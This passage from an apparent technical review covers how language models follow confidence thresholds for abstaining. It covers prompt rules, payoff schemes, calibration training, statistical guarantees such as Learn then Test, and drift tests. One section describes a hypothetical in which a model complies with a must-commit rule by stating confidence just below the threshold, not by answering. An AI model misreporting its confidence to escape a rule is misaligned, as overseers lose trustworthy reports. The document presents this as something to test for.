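| GPT-5-nano | −0.274 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

On GPQA Diamond, nearly all of the improvement came from withholding answers. A program that never answered would score 0, and the best of the three models scored 0.007 with the code. The positive scores are small partly because the scaling makes a right answer worth only 1/101 at a penalty of 100.

On GSM8K, the code helped nine of the ten models but slightly hurt GPT-5-nano, which understates its confidence on easy arithmetic, so the code withheld correct answers. Using code guarantees that the system applies the threshold, but not that the confidence is accurate.

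### A threshold in the prompt

In one experiment in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the prompt stated a confidence threshold, T%. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B answered 1,000 four-option questions from SimpleQA, with thresholds from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The prompt told the model to rate the probability that its answer was correct, without writing the number down. The model had to give the number of its answer if it was more than T% confident, and output "5", which meant asking an all-knowing model for advice, if it was less than T% confident. This combined a may-commit and a must-commit rule at the same threshold, although the prompt didn't specify what to do at exactly T%.

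All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. To see how closely they followed it, the study fitted a curve that predicts abstention from the threshold, the difficulty of the question and the model's confidence. The confidence came from an earlier run without an option to abstain, and was based on recalibrated token probabilities. The last column of this table follows from the steepness of the fitted curves:

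| Model | Weight of confidence relative to threshold | Threshold at which a model with 80% confidence abstains half the time | Rise in threshold that takes abstention from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 46 | 86 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 54 | 46 points |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | 76 | 109 points |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | 67 | 81 points |
| Exact compliance | 1 | 80 | 0 points |

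The models followed the threshold only loosely. When its confidence was 80%, GPT-4o should have answered at every threshold below 80%, but it already abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. When its confidence was 60% and the threshold was 20%, the rule also required an answer, but the fitted curve gives a 58% chance that GPT-4o would abstain.

The published figures in the third column, including the 76 that makes DeepSeek look nearly exact, seem to leave out the effect of difficulty. If so, they apply only to the very hardest questions. At average difficulty, the same coefficients give about 97 for DeepSeek and about 62 for Gemma.

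The transitions may look gradual partly because the measured confidence only approximates whatever the model used to decide whether to answer. Errors in that approximation would make even a sharp rule look gradual. They don't affect the accuracy of GPT-4o's answers, which rose by only about 1.1 percentage points for every ten points of threshold. If the model had followed the rule with calibrated confidence, more than 90% of the answers it gave at a threshold of 90 would have been right. GPT-4o was right 64% of the time when it had to answer everything, so a gain of about 11 points over the whole range is unlikely to have raised its accuracy above 90%.

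The prompt's wording also mattered a great deal. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80, and the threshold had no statistically clear effect. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100. The study used the paraphrase that produced 100% abstention at that threshold. It says much the same as the original, with "should your confidence be above" in place of "if you are more than", so a developer can't tell from reading a prompt whether a model will follow it.

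Gemma's results also describe a favourable case because they come from the most effective paraphrase. The study tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions when free to do so. The four remaining models may therefore be more willing to abstain than most.

### Confidence measured while the rule is in view

Checking whether a model follows the rule can mislead if its confidence is measured while the rule is in the prompt. *Causal Evidence* shows this with GPT-4o. Using confidence from the run without the rule, abstention correlated about equally strongly with the threshold (0.63) and with confidence (−0.69). Using confidence measured under the rule, the correlation with confidence strengthened to −0.91 and the correlation with the threshold fell to 0.11. Confidence measured under the rule already reflected the threshold,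 so the decisions seemed to follow from confidence alone.

Part of this is arithmetic, because under the rule the model divides its probability among four answers and "5". If the threshold makes "5" more likely, less is left for the four answers, and the highest of their probabilities will usually fall. This result concerns token-probability confidence. The models wrote only a single digit, so the experiment can't show whether stated confidence would shift the same way.

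The researchers also asked the models for their confidence in a separate call without the rule. These stated confidences helped predict when all four models would abstain under the rule, though only slightly for DeepSeek. For Gemma, they predicted abstention better than token probabilities did, even though they were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### How both results can hold

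The models in one study ignored penalties, while those in the other responded to thresholds. The simplest explanation is that the threshold task was easier. With a threshold of 90, the model only has to compare its confidence to that number, whereas it has to work out the threshold first if it is given a penalty of 9. The threshold prompt also listed abstention as a numbered option and described it as asking for advice, which models may choose more readily than giving up.

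Other differences could also matter. Wang and colleagues mostly tested newer models, including several that reason before answering, and some of their questions were much harder. Neither study gave the same models both a penalty and a threshold, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

The studies also used different standards. *Causal Evidence* tested whether abstention rises with the threshold, while Wang and colleagues tested whether each decision follows the rule, with the model answering when its confidence is above the threshold and abstaining when it is below. Suppose a model abstains on 5% of questions at a threshold of 10 and on 25% at a threshold of 90. With 1,000 questions at each threshold, the difference is statistically very clear. But if the model's confidence is below 90% on most questions, it still answers most of the questions on which it should abstain.

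For a developer who has to put the gate in the prompt, this favours stating the threshold rather than the penalty, and testing several wordings on the model they will use. Even then, the threshold is better seen as a way to make the model more or less cautious than as a limit on its output.

### Paying for "I don't know"

A developer can also announce a reward for abstaining. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Answering has the higher expected score when the probability of being right is above 0.70. At 0.70, the expected score for answering is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, the same as for abstaining. The prompt also asked the model to state its confidence and listed five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence.

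After each abstention, a second prompt made the model give its best guess. This shows whether the model had withheld wrong answers or right ones. The main test used PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about little-known subjects. Zong and colleagues compared the prompt with a gate in code that ranked answers by stated confidence and accepted the same number:

| Model | Coverage | Selective error, I-CALM | Selective error, gate in code | Correct guesses among withheld answers, I-CALM |
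|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 35.5% | 32.3% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 32.2% | 33.0% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 51.5% | 57.1% | 9% |

The last column, calculated from the published rates, estimates what a must-commit rule would have gained on the withheld questions. GPT-5 mini was right on 64% of the questions it chose to answer but only about 20% of those it had to guess, so forcing it to answer would have added about four wrong answers for every right one. These are free-text questions, and guesses between "up" and "down" would be right more often.

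Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM was on average 28.7% better than the best comparable method at withholding wrong answers while letting right ones through, but the results varied widely by model. It was about 78% better for Llama 3 8B, a small older model, and 16% better for Gemini, but 8% worse for GPT-5 mini, for which applying a threshold in code worked better than asking the model to decide.

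By the prompt's scoring, none of the three models did well. GPT-5 mini earned an average of about 0.34 points per question, while abstaining every time would have earned 0.40. With a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, it answered only 29% of the questions and got 22% of those wrong, which would have earned it about 0.45 by the same scoring. The plain instruction did not work for every model, since Llama answered just 0.2% of the questions with it.

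The payoffs influenced the models, but the models did not follow the confidence thresholds that the payoffs implied. In a test with GPT-5 mini, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 points should have raised the threshold for answering from 0.70 to over 0.99. The selective error hardly changed, going from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points reduced the selective error to 28.5%. With 40 points for abstaining and at most 1 for answering, the model should never have answered, but it still answered about two thirds of the questions it could get right.

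The lack of response to penalties matches Wang and colleagues' results. The response to the reward suggests that a model may react more to a prompt that rewards abstaining than to one that penalizes errors, even if both imply the same threshold.

Asking GPT-5 mini to state its confidence also changed how often it answered. When Zong and colleagues removed that request and kept the rest of the prompt, the share of questions it answered fell from 56% to 25%. The error rate among those answers also fell, from 36% to 26%, but the model withheld many more answers that would have been right. A developer who adds a confidence request only to collect data may therefore cause the model to answer much more often.

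The approach also worked on other models and datasets, at least in relative terms. In 14 of 15 model-dataset combinations, the full prompt was better at withholding wrong answers while keeping right ones than versions without the principles or the reward for abstaining. The gain varied in size and was most consistent on PopQA.

### Why training rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues (2025) trace models' reluctance to abstain to how developers score them. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, which is never worse than abstaining. A model trained or selected using such scores should guess even when p is 0.05.

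Their remedy is to include a confidence target in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and explain that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points while "I don't know" scores 0. The model gets both the threshold and the penalty, so it doesn't have to derive one from the other.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could learn to follow such targets. (This Wu is not the lead author of *BAS*.) Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on mathematics problems. They gave each problem a random t between 0 and 1 and scored answers as just described.

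The training didn't work, and the share of refusals afterwards hardly depended on t. The model refused too often at t = 0, where a wrong answer carried no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at t = 1, where it should never have answered. The ratio of right to wrong answers didn't improve as t rose. Wu and colleagues suggest that the changing threshold made the reward too noisy to learn from.

This was a preliminary experiment with a short training run, so a larger model or a better method might succeed. But it shows that stating the threshold, penalty and reward together is not always enough to make a model follow the rule, even with training.

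### Training the number instead

Wu and colleagues then used code to apply the threshold, t. The model wrote an answer and a confidence p, and the program abstained whenever p was below t, so training only had to make p accurate. They averaged the reward over all thresholds so that it didn't depend on a particular one.

For a given t, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 2t − 1. An answer with probability q of being right is worth 2q − 1, so answering beats abstaining exactly when q is above t. If all thresholds are equally common, the program answers for the share p of them and abstains for the rest. The abstentions contribute

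∫ₚ¹ (2t − 1) dt = p − p².

A right answer adds p to this and a wrong one subtracts p, so the average rewards are

right: 2p − p² = 1 − (1 − p)²,

wrong: −p².

This equals 1 point for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error used in the Brier score. Damani and colleagues (2025) had already trained models with a reward of this form. Wu and colleagues say that work improved calibration without reducing reasoning performance.

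At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. As with the Brier score, stating its honest confidence earns the model the most on average. With an honest confidence of q, the expected reward is q², so the model also gains from being right more often. It can't gain by getting easy questions wrong on purpose so that its stated confidence is accurate.

*BAS* also averages over all thresholds, but it doesn't limit the loss for a wrong answer given with nearly 100% confidence. Here, a model can lose at most 1 point per answer.

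A second version gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, with a density proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)). Its rewards are logarithmic:

right: log(p/ε) / log((1 − ε)/ε),

wrong: log((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) / log((1 − ε)/ε).

The small constant ε keeps p away from 0 and 1, where the logarithms would be infinite. With ε = 0.01, the loss for a wrong answer doubles from 0.50 at 90% confidence to 1.00 at 99%. Under the first reward, the loss rises only from 0.81 to 0.98 over the same range.

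In a third version, Wu and colleagues take confidence from the critic, a second network in the training method that predicts how well a response will score. They use its prediction at the end of the response instead of the model's stated confidence. A developer needs access to the critic, so this version can't be used with a model that is available only through an API.

The first test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The second was SimpleQA, which has nothing to do with the training problems:

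| Model | BeyondAIME, accuracy | BeyondAIME, calibration error | BeyondAIME, AUROC | SimpleQA, accuracy | SimpleQA, calibration error | SimpleQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 6% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Trained on correctness only | 36% | 0.56 | 0.79 | – | – | – |
| Trained with Brier term | 40% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 6% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Trained with logarithmic reward | 36% | 0.17 | 0.85 | – | – | – |
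| Critic | 39% | 0.06 | 0.88 | 3% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 44% | 0.10 | 0.84 |

On mathematics, training with the Brier term greatly improved both calibration and ranking compared with training on correctness alone. The AUROC, which measures ranking, rose from 0.79 to 0.90 with no loss of accuracy. Recalibration alone could not have improved the ranking this much. Results were similar on AIME 2024, an easier competition, with a calibration error of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.96.

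Wu and colleagues emphasise a comparison in which their small model's confidence was better than GPT-5's at selecting right answers, though the answers it selected were still less reliable than GPT-5's. They measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved when code applied confidence thresholds across the whole range. One version of the small model improved by a factor of about 2.2, from 0.6 right answers for every wrong one to about 1.4. GPT-5 improved by a factor of 1.2, from 2.1 to about 2.6.

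### How far does the training transfer?

The model had trained only on mathematics, and its ability to rank answers transferred to SimpleQA better than its calibration did. Its AUROC on SimpleQA rose from 0.56 to 0.70. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, which is still very large. That is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's error of 0.45 but worse than Grok-4's 0.31, although Wu and colleagues describe it as on a par with both.

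A model that is right on 6% of the questions and has a calibration error of 0.46 must state an average confidence of about 50%. We can estimate from the published results that a program gating answers at 50% confidence would have committed on 40 to 52% of the questions, and that at least 89% of those answers would have been wrong. A must-commit rule at the same threshold would have required all of those answers.

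On SimpleQA, the critic had an AUROC of 0.73, slightly above that of the stated confidence, but its calibration error was 0.67. On BeyondAIME, its calibration error was only 0.06, the lowest of all the models tested. A developer who moves a trained model to a new task therefore needs to recalibrate it for that task.

The same training can produce a confidence for each step of a solution, even though only the final answer has a label. Wu and colleagues combined the step confidences into a confidence for the whole solution by multiplying them or by taking the lowest. Ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%, so the product can be reasonably low for a wrong solution even when the model is overconfident in every step. If the lowest is used instead, the model must give at least one step a confidence of 11% to get the same result. Taking the lowest ranked individual steps better, with an AUROC of 0.79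 compared with 0.74, while multiplying gave slightly better confidences for whole solutions.

When a system bases a directional answer on several findings, step confidences could show which finding is weak before the system commits. But the evidence for them comes from mathematics, where GPT-5 judged each step, and correctness is easier to define for a mathematical step than for a reading of a company's prospects.

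In all the successful versions, training taught the model to state its confidence more accurately, and code, rather than the model, applied the threshold.

### Testing a deployed rule

A developer can test whether a rule in the prompt improves decisions by running the same cases with and without it. Both versions should ask for confidence in the same words, because the request can change how often a model commits. Running each version several times shows how much the replies vary by chance.

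Suppose the rule is "if your confidence is 70 or above, name a direction", and the developer has 1,000 past market cases:

| Reply | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Directional | 600 | 650 |
| Neutral, 70 or above | 150 | 0 |
| Neutral, 60 to 69 | 50 | 145 |
| Neutral, below 60 | 200 | 205 |

Every reply in the second run complies with the rule, but mostly through lower stated confidence rather than more directional answers. Directional answers rose by only 50, while neutral answers with confidence just below the threshold rose by 95.

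Models tend to state round numbers, so some confidence values would cluster at 65 even without the rule. The size of the cluster therefore has to be compared with that in the run without the rule. If the rule causes the clustering, repeating the test with a threshold of 80 should move the cluster to just below 80.

A model may sometimes lower its number without evading the rule, because the rule may have led it to report its confidence in a direction instead of in "neutral". A reply of "neutral, 82" could then become "neutral, 15", which is more useful. Such changes would spread the numbers over the lower part of the scale, whereas a model making the smallest change that satisfies the rule would give numbers just under the threshold.

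The experiments described above could not have revealed this gathering. Wang and colleagues asked for a confidence without mentioning a threshold. *Causal Evidence* mentioned a threshold but told the models not to write their confidence down. Zong and colleagues announced payoffs, and a model would have had to work out the threshold from them. The flat confidences under Wang and colleagues' penalties suggest that models don't readily adjust their numbers to the stakes, but a visible threshold invites them to do so much more directly.

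The remaining step is to score the commitments that the rule forced, which are the cases that were neutral without the rule and directional with it. The table doesn't identify them, because an increase of 50 directional answers could mean that 80 cases became directional and 30 became neutral. Suppose the developer compares the replies case by case and finds 80 forced commitments, of which 36 are right. If a right call gains one point, a wrong call loses one, and a neutral answer scores zero, the forced commitments lose 8 points overall. The accuracy of all 650 directional answers could still look good, because most of them would have been directional without the rule.

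Eighty forced commitments are too few for a firm conclusion. A success rate of 45% has a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be above 50%. With 400 forced commitments the error would fall to about 2.5 points, but at the same rate of 80 per 1,000 the developer would need 5,000 cases. Cases in which the model never changes its reply don't help to judge the rule.

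The developer can also use the run without the rule to test applying the threshold in code. If that run's prompt asks for the probability of every label, software can output the likelier direction only when its probability meets the threshold. The developer can then score these commitments on the same cases as those from the prompt rule. If they do at least as well, the developer can leave the threshold out of the prompt so that the model can't adjust its confidence to it.

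## What can a gate guarantee about the decisions it lets through?

A gate in code guarantees that no answer with a stated confidence below the threshold gets through, but not how many of the accepted answers are right. A developer who wants at least 95% of them to be right has to choose the threshold using labelled cases, and a threshold that reached 95% on those cases may do worse on new ones.

One reason is that the sample is finite. Suppose 94% of the decisions a gate accepts are correct. In almost one in four samples of 400 accepted, labelled cases, at least 380 will be correct, giving a measured accuracy of 95% or more.

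The other reason is that the developer chose the threshold on the same cases. Under what Brom calls the point rule, the developer tries thresholds from the lowest upward and keeps the first one whose accepted cases were at least 95% correct. Each threshold tried could pass by luck. The rule also stops as soon as the measured accuracy reaches the target, so the true accuracy is usually close to 95% and may be above or below it. Brom gives a rough argument that the accepted cases in new data will be at least 95% correct only about half the time.

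Calibrated confidences don't remove this problem. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the risk of a threshold chosen on limited data as a statistical question separate from calibration.

### How many cases does a 95% claim need?

In the simplest case, the threshold is fixed in advance and all the accepted answers are correct. If the true accuracy were 95%, the chance of n correct answers in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 answers and 4.8% for 59. After 59 correct answers in a row, the developer can therefore claim an accuracy of at least 95% with 95% confidence, because a less accurate gate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.

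One of the two percentages is the accuracy the developer promises. The other describes the method, which produces a false claim for at most one in 20 calibration samples.

A single error makes the claim much more expensive. With a true accuracy of 95%, the chance of at most one error in n answers is

0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹,

which first falls below 5% at n = 93. The developer then needs 92 right answers out of 93, an observed accuracy of 98.9%, to claim 95%. With two errors the number is 124. A claim of 99% accuracy needs 299 cases even without an error.

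Only accepted cases count toward the 59, so if the gate accepts 30% of the traffic, the developer has to label about 200 cases. Brom gives 58 because he uses a Bayesian version of the calculation, which starts as if the developer had already seen one right answer.

### Clopper–Pearson and Learn then Test

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this reasoning to any number of errors. If k of n accepted cases are wrong, the upper bound is the error rate at which the probability of k or fewer errors is 5%. At any higher error rate, that probability is even lower. In the earlier example of 100 answers, 6 of the 30 answers at 90% confidence were wrong, which gives an observed error rate of 20% and an upper bound of 36%. With 60 errors in 300 answers, the observed rate would still be 20%, but the bound would fall to about 24%.

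This bound holds for one threshold. A developer who tries several and keeps the best gives each of them a 5% chance of passing wrongly, and these chances add up. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds, each may have only a 0.5% chance of passing wrongly, so the error-free run must grow from 59 cases to 104.

*Learn then Test* (2021) introduced a general method for such choices. Brom describes a version that tests the thresholds in a fixed order and so avoids dividing the 5%:

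1. List the thresholds before looking at the labels, starting with the highest.
2. For each threshold, count the accepted cases and the errors among them. Calculate the probability of so few errors if the true accuracy were exactly 95%. This is the p-value.
3. Skip a threshold that accepts too few cases to pass even without an error.
4. Go down the list while the p-value is at most 0.05. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

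Suppose the labelled cases give these counts:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed accuracy | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 0.13 | skip |
| 95 | 100 | 1 | 99.0% | 0.04 | pass |
| 90 | 200 | 4 | 98.0% | 0.03 | pass |
| 80 | 300 | 11 | 96.3% | 0.18 | fail, stop |
| 70 | 400 | 20 | 95.0% | 0.56 | not tested |

Learn then Test sets the threshold at 90, which accepts 200 cases. If no threshold below 70 reaches 95% accuracy, the point rule sets the threshold at 70, which accepts 400 cases, although these data barely distinguish the accuracy at 70 from 94%.

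The fixed order keeps the total risk to at most 5%. The method can end at a threshold with a true accuracy below 95% only if the first such threshold on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many thresholds follow. If no threshold passes, the gate lets nothing through.

All of this assumes that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Statisticians call the cases exchangeable if shuffling old and new ones together would not change their joint probability. The model, prompt and code also have to stay the same. If a must-commit rule turns "neutral, 82" into "up", the developer has to score "up" in the calibration data, because that is the answer the system will give.

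### The average decision, and every other kind

The guarantee covers accepted decisions on average. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines risk in this setting as the loss averaged over the distribution of test cases. As with calibration, the average can be good even when results for some subgroups are much worse.

In practice, error rates often differ between groups of cases that pass the same gate. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) used a single threshold to target a 10% error rate for Laya, one of the two models in Brom's study. With recalibrated confidences, the gate accepted 46% of the cases, and 10.5% of the accepted decisions were wrong. The error rate was 4% on yes-or-no questions and 15% on questions with eleven or more options.

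Accuracy at the same threshold can differ even more between tasks. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) applied a threshold of 0.95 to Jev, the other model that Brom tested. When Jev checked answers, 28% of its judgments passed the threshold, and 99% of those were accurate. When it compared two responses, 38% passed and 87% of those were accurate. When it rated responses, 1.7% passed and 69% of those were accurate.

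A developer can set a separate threshold for each subgroup, but each threshold needs its own labelled cases. Brom tried one threshold for each type of request, which left about 17 calibration cases per type. At a target of 99%, the bounded rule he used accepted no cases. The point rule accepted some, but missed the target in 34 to 85% of the trials. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) addresses guarantees for groups.

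The same problem occurs across time periods. A gate can be right 95% of the time over a year but much less often in one month. Brom also found this for thresholds calibrated on time-series data pooled across months.

A calibration sample gives no guarantee about any single decision. Brom searched for the typos that would do the most damage to individual messages. A single such typo changed 27.5% of 200 Portuguese decisions by a version of Laya trained on similar requests. Before the typos, the median confidence of the decisions they changed was 0.9999.

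### How often do thresholds keep their promise?

Brom measured how much the choice of rule matters. He used the option probabilities of Jev and Laya, which resemble token probabilities rather than stated confidence. Most of the data came from MASSIVE, a collection of short requests to a voice assistant in 52 locales (combinations of language and region). For each request, the model picked the user's intent from five options.

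In each evaluation, Brom treated a fixed set of labelled cases as the whole population. He repeatedly drew a calibration sample from it, used a rule to choose a threshold, and checked the accuracy of the accepted cases in the full set. He counted a guarantee as broken if the accuracy was below the target in clearly more than 5% of the draws.

The point rule broke its promise in 147 of 190 evaluations, and Learn then Test in none. The safety came at the price of coverage:

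| Model | Evaluations | Accepted, point rule | Draws below target, point rule | Accepted, Learn then Test | Draws below target, Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 18 | 66% | 29% | 48% | 1.2% |
| Laya as released | 82 | 28% | 48% | 9% | 1.0% |
| Laya, further trained | 90 | 74% | 32% | 65% | 1.7% |

A draw in which no threshold passed counts as meeting the guarantee. A rule can therefore look safe by accepting nothing, which is why the coverage columns matter. For Laya as released, applying the guarantee removed about two thirds of the automatic decisions.

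Brom also tested a rule that uses a bound but checks every threshold and keeps the lowest one that passes, even if a higher one failed. It accepted more cases than Learn then Test in 128 evaluations and never accepted fewer. But it has no guarantee, and it missed its target in one evaluation, with six more too close to call. The risk is greatest when the rule skips a failed threshold and picks a lower one that accepts many more cases.

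Brom did not register this comparison in advance, so it is exploratory. The difference is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, and he cites two other studies in which simple thresholds missed their targets about half the time.

### When the cases change

The 190 evaluations drew calibration and test cases from the same population. Brom then changed the cases in several ways. He wrote the analyses for the new items, languages and typing noise before running them, but classed them as exploratory. He preregistered only the main claim about drift as a confirmatory test.

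| Change | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New items from the same dataset | Learn then Test kept its promise in 4 of 6 cases | Planned, exploratory |
| From English to 51 other locales | Jev kept a 95% promise in 8 | Planned, exploratory |
| Typing noise, 12 conditions | A 95% promise broke in 9 for Jev and 11 for further-trained Laya | Planned, exploratory |
| Drift, with a Bayesian retraining loop | The loop did not meet its criterion | Preregistered |
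| Drift, with a new threshold every 500 items | Fewest periods below target | Exploratory |

The new items were about 3,000 requests in each of two languages, from parts of MASSIVE that Brom had not sampled. On the Portuguese requests, the further-trained Laya was 96.5% accurate instead of 97.5%. That one-point difference was enough to break a 99% guarantee in 30% of the draws, even with Learn then Test.

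A gate's slack is the amount of accuracy it can lose before it falls below its target. In English, Jev's accepted answers were 96.2% accurate, 1.2 points above the 95% target. The gate still met the target in every locale where accuracy fell by 1.1 points or less, and missed it in all the others. Jev's calibration error stayed between 0.009 and 0.030 across all locales, so checking calibration alone would not have revealed the failures.

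Recalibrating in each language helped only partly. With 1,000 labelled cases per locale, Learn then Test met the guarantee for the released version of Laya in 35 of the 51 locales, compared with 3 for the point rule, but it accepted only 4.5% of cases in the median locale. Brom tested each locale on one fixed set of items, so some of the remaining failures may be sampling error.

The typing noise consisted of ordinary mistakes such as swapped or missing letters, and some conditions also included missing accents and punctuation. It reduced Jev's accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points on average. But most gates exceed their target only slightly, so even a loss this small can make a gate miss its target. A developer can prepare for this by calibrating on messages with the same kinds of mistakes as the real traffic.

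For the drift tests, Brom built three streams of 9,000 requests that changed partway through. In one, five new topics appeared; in another, the language switched from Portuguese to English; and in the third, two pairs of intents swapped labels. The retraining loop checked a sample of the accepted answers and retrained the model when the sample made it nearly certain that accuracy had fallen below 95%. The preregistered criterion required the loop to cost less than the best competing method in at least two streams, without falling below the promised accuracy much more often. It cost less only in the language stream, where the change hardly affected accuracy.

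Choosing the threshold again with Learn then Test every 500 items worked better in the two streams where accuracy fell. Even so, 37% and 21% of the periods after the change were below target, compared with 94% and 96% for a fixed gate. The method also needed many more labels than the retraining loop, with people reviewing 302 and 572 of every 1,000 items instead of 110 and 133.

### Do the bounds work for stated confidence?

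The Clopper–Pearson bound and Learn then Test use confidence only to rank cases, so they also work with stated confidence. A poor ranking reduces coverage but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

Shen (2026) tested this directly in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. Eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions suggest wrong answers. Shen used 200 labelled questions per task to choose a threshold, applying the Clopper–Pearson bound and dividing the 5% among the candidate thresholds.

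With an error limit of 20%, only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and task received a threshold:

| Model and task | Error without a gate | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC-Challenge | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

On ARC-Challenge, both models were already well within the limit without a gate, so the stated confidence contributed little. TruthfulQA was the only benchmark where the answers selected by stated confidence were clearly more accurate than the full set, and there the gate had to withhold more than half of all answers.

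With an error limit of 10%, no combination received a threshold, largely because the calibration set had only 200 questions. A gate that accepts all 200 can have at most 12 errors, or 6%, to pass at that limit, even before any correction for trying several thresholds. The most accurate model was wrong on about 8% of the questions.

A refusal to set a threshold doesn't prove that the model's error rate is over the limit. Gemma 3 12B received no threshold at the 20% limit, yet it was wrong on only 10.8% of the ARC-Challenge test questions. The calibration set had 200 questions, fewer than the test set, and was evidently too small to establish that the error rate was below 20%.

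Shen also applied thresholds set on ARC-Challenge to TruthfulQA. All five models in this test exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. These models are small, so the coverage figures may not apply to stronger ones, but the numbers of labelled cases required for a given error count still apply.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, used a different score, semantic entropy. The model answers each question ten times, and the score measures how widely the answers differ in meaning. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-text answers, the Clopper–Pearson version of their method gave these results for an error limit of 5%:

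| Model | Error without a gate | Trials without a threshold | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 0 of 100 | 72% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 0 of 100 | 62% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 34 of 100 | 24% | 3.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 99 of 100 | 30% | 5.7% |

Coverage is much better here than in Shen's tests, but each answer takes ten model calls, and half of the data was used for calibration. The error rates also depend on the grading. Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if it was similar enough to the reference answer, so the guarantee covers similarity to that reference rather than truth.

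The last row shows a limitation of such guarantees. They ensure that the method will rarely return a bad threshold, but a refusal to return one counts as a success. When nearly all calibration samples lead to a refusal, the few that produce a threshold tend to be those with low error by chance. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the method returned a threshold for Vicuna 13B in only 14 of 100 trials. The average error in those trials was 5.5%, above the limit, at a coverage of 4%.

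The published algorithm also differs from the procedure in the proof. The theorem requires a list of thresholds fixed in advance and divides the permitted risk among them. The algorithm tries every score in the calibration data as a threshold, allows each the full risk, and continues after a failure. Dong and Shinnou call this fixed-sequence testing and justify it by saying that the error rate changes almost steadily with the threshold. But fixed-sequence testing stops at the first failure, so the proof doesn't cover the algorithm. The algorithm resembles the rule in Brom's study that examined every threshold, which usually met its target but had no guarantee.

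### What ties do to a threshold

A threshold cannot separate cases with the same confidence. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, measured how often cases share the same stated confidence, using nine models and three sets of yes-or-no questions. In the median combination of model and dataset, the model used only six confidence levels, and 58% of the cases shared a single level.

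Suppose that of 1,000 cases, 100 have a stated confidence above 95 and are right 99% of the time, while 580 have a confidence of exactly 95 and are right 94% of the time. A gate that requires confidence above 95 accepts 100 cases. Lowering the threshold to include 95 raises that to 680, but with an accuracy of 94.7%. A developer who has promised 95% accuracy can therefore accept only 10% of cases, because a threshold can't separate cases with the same confidence. Software could accept a random 300 of the tied cases and reach 95.25%, but then a person would review a random selection of the tied cases.

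Rounding has the same effect. Jev returns probabilities with two decimals, and in one of Brom's Portuguese tests, 728 of 1,000 answers had a probability of exactly 1.00. Four of them were wrong, so the observed accuracy was 99.45%. If these were the calibration data for a 99% promise, the p-value would be about 0.15 and the threshold would fail. With four errors, the developer would need 913 accepted cases to pass. The developer also couldn't set a stricter threshold, because 1.00 is the highest possible probability.

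Asking for more decimals doesn't help. When Sun and colleagues asked for three, the confidences ranked the cases worse in all six combinations they tested. Asking ten sub-questions per case and combining the replies with a fitted statistical model produced a median of 228 confidence levels. This gives much finer control over coverage, but it improved the ranking in only 4 of 25 combinations and requires ten calls per case.

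### What no threshold can reach

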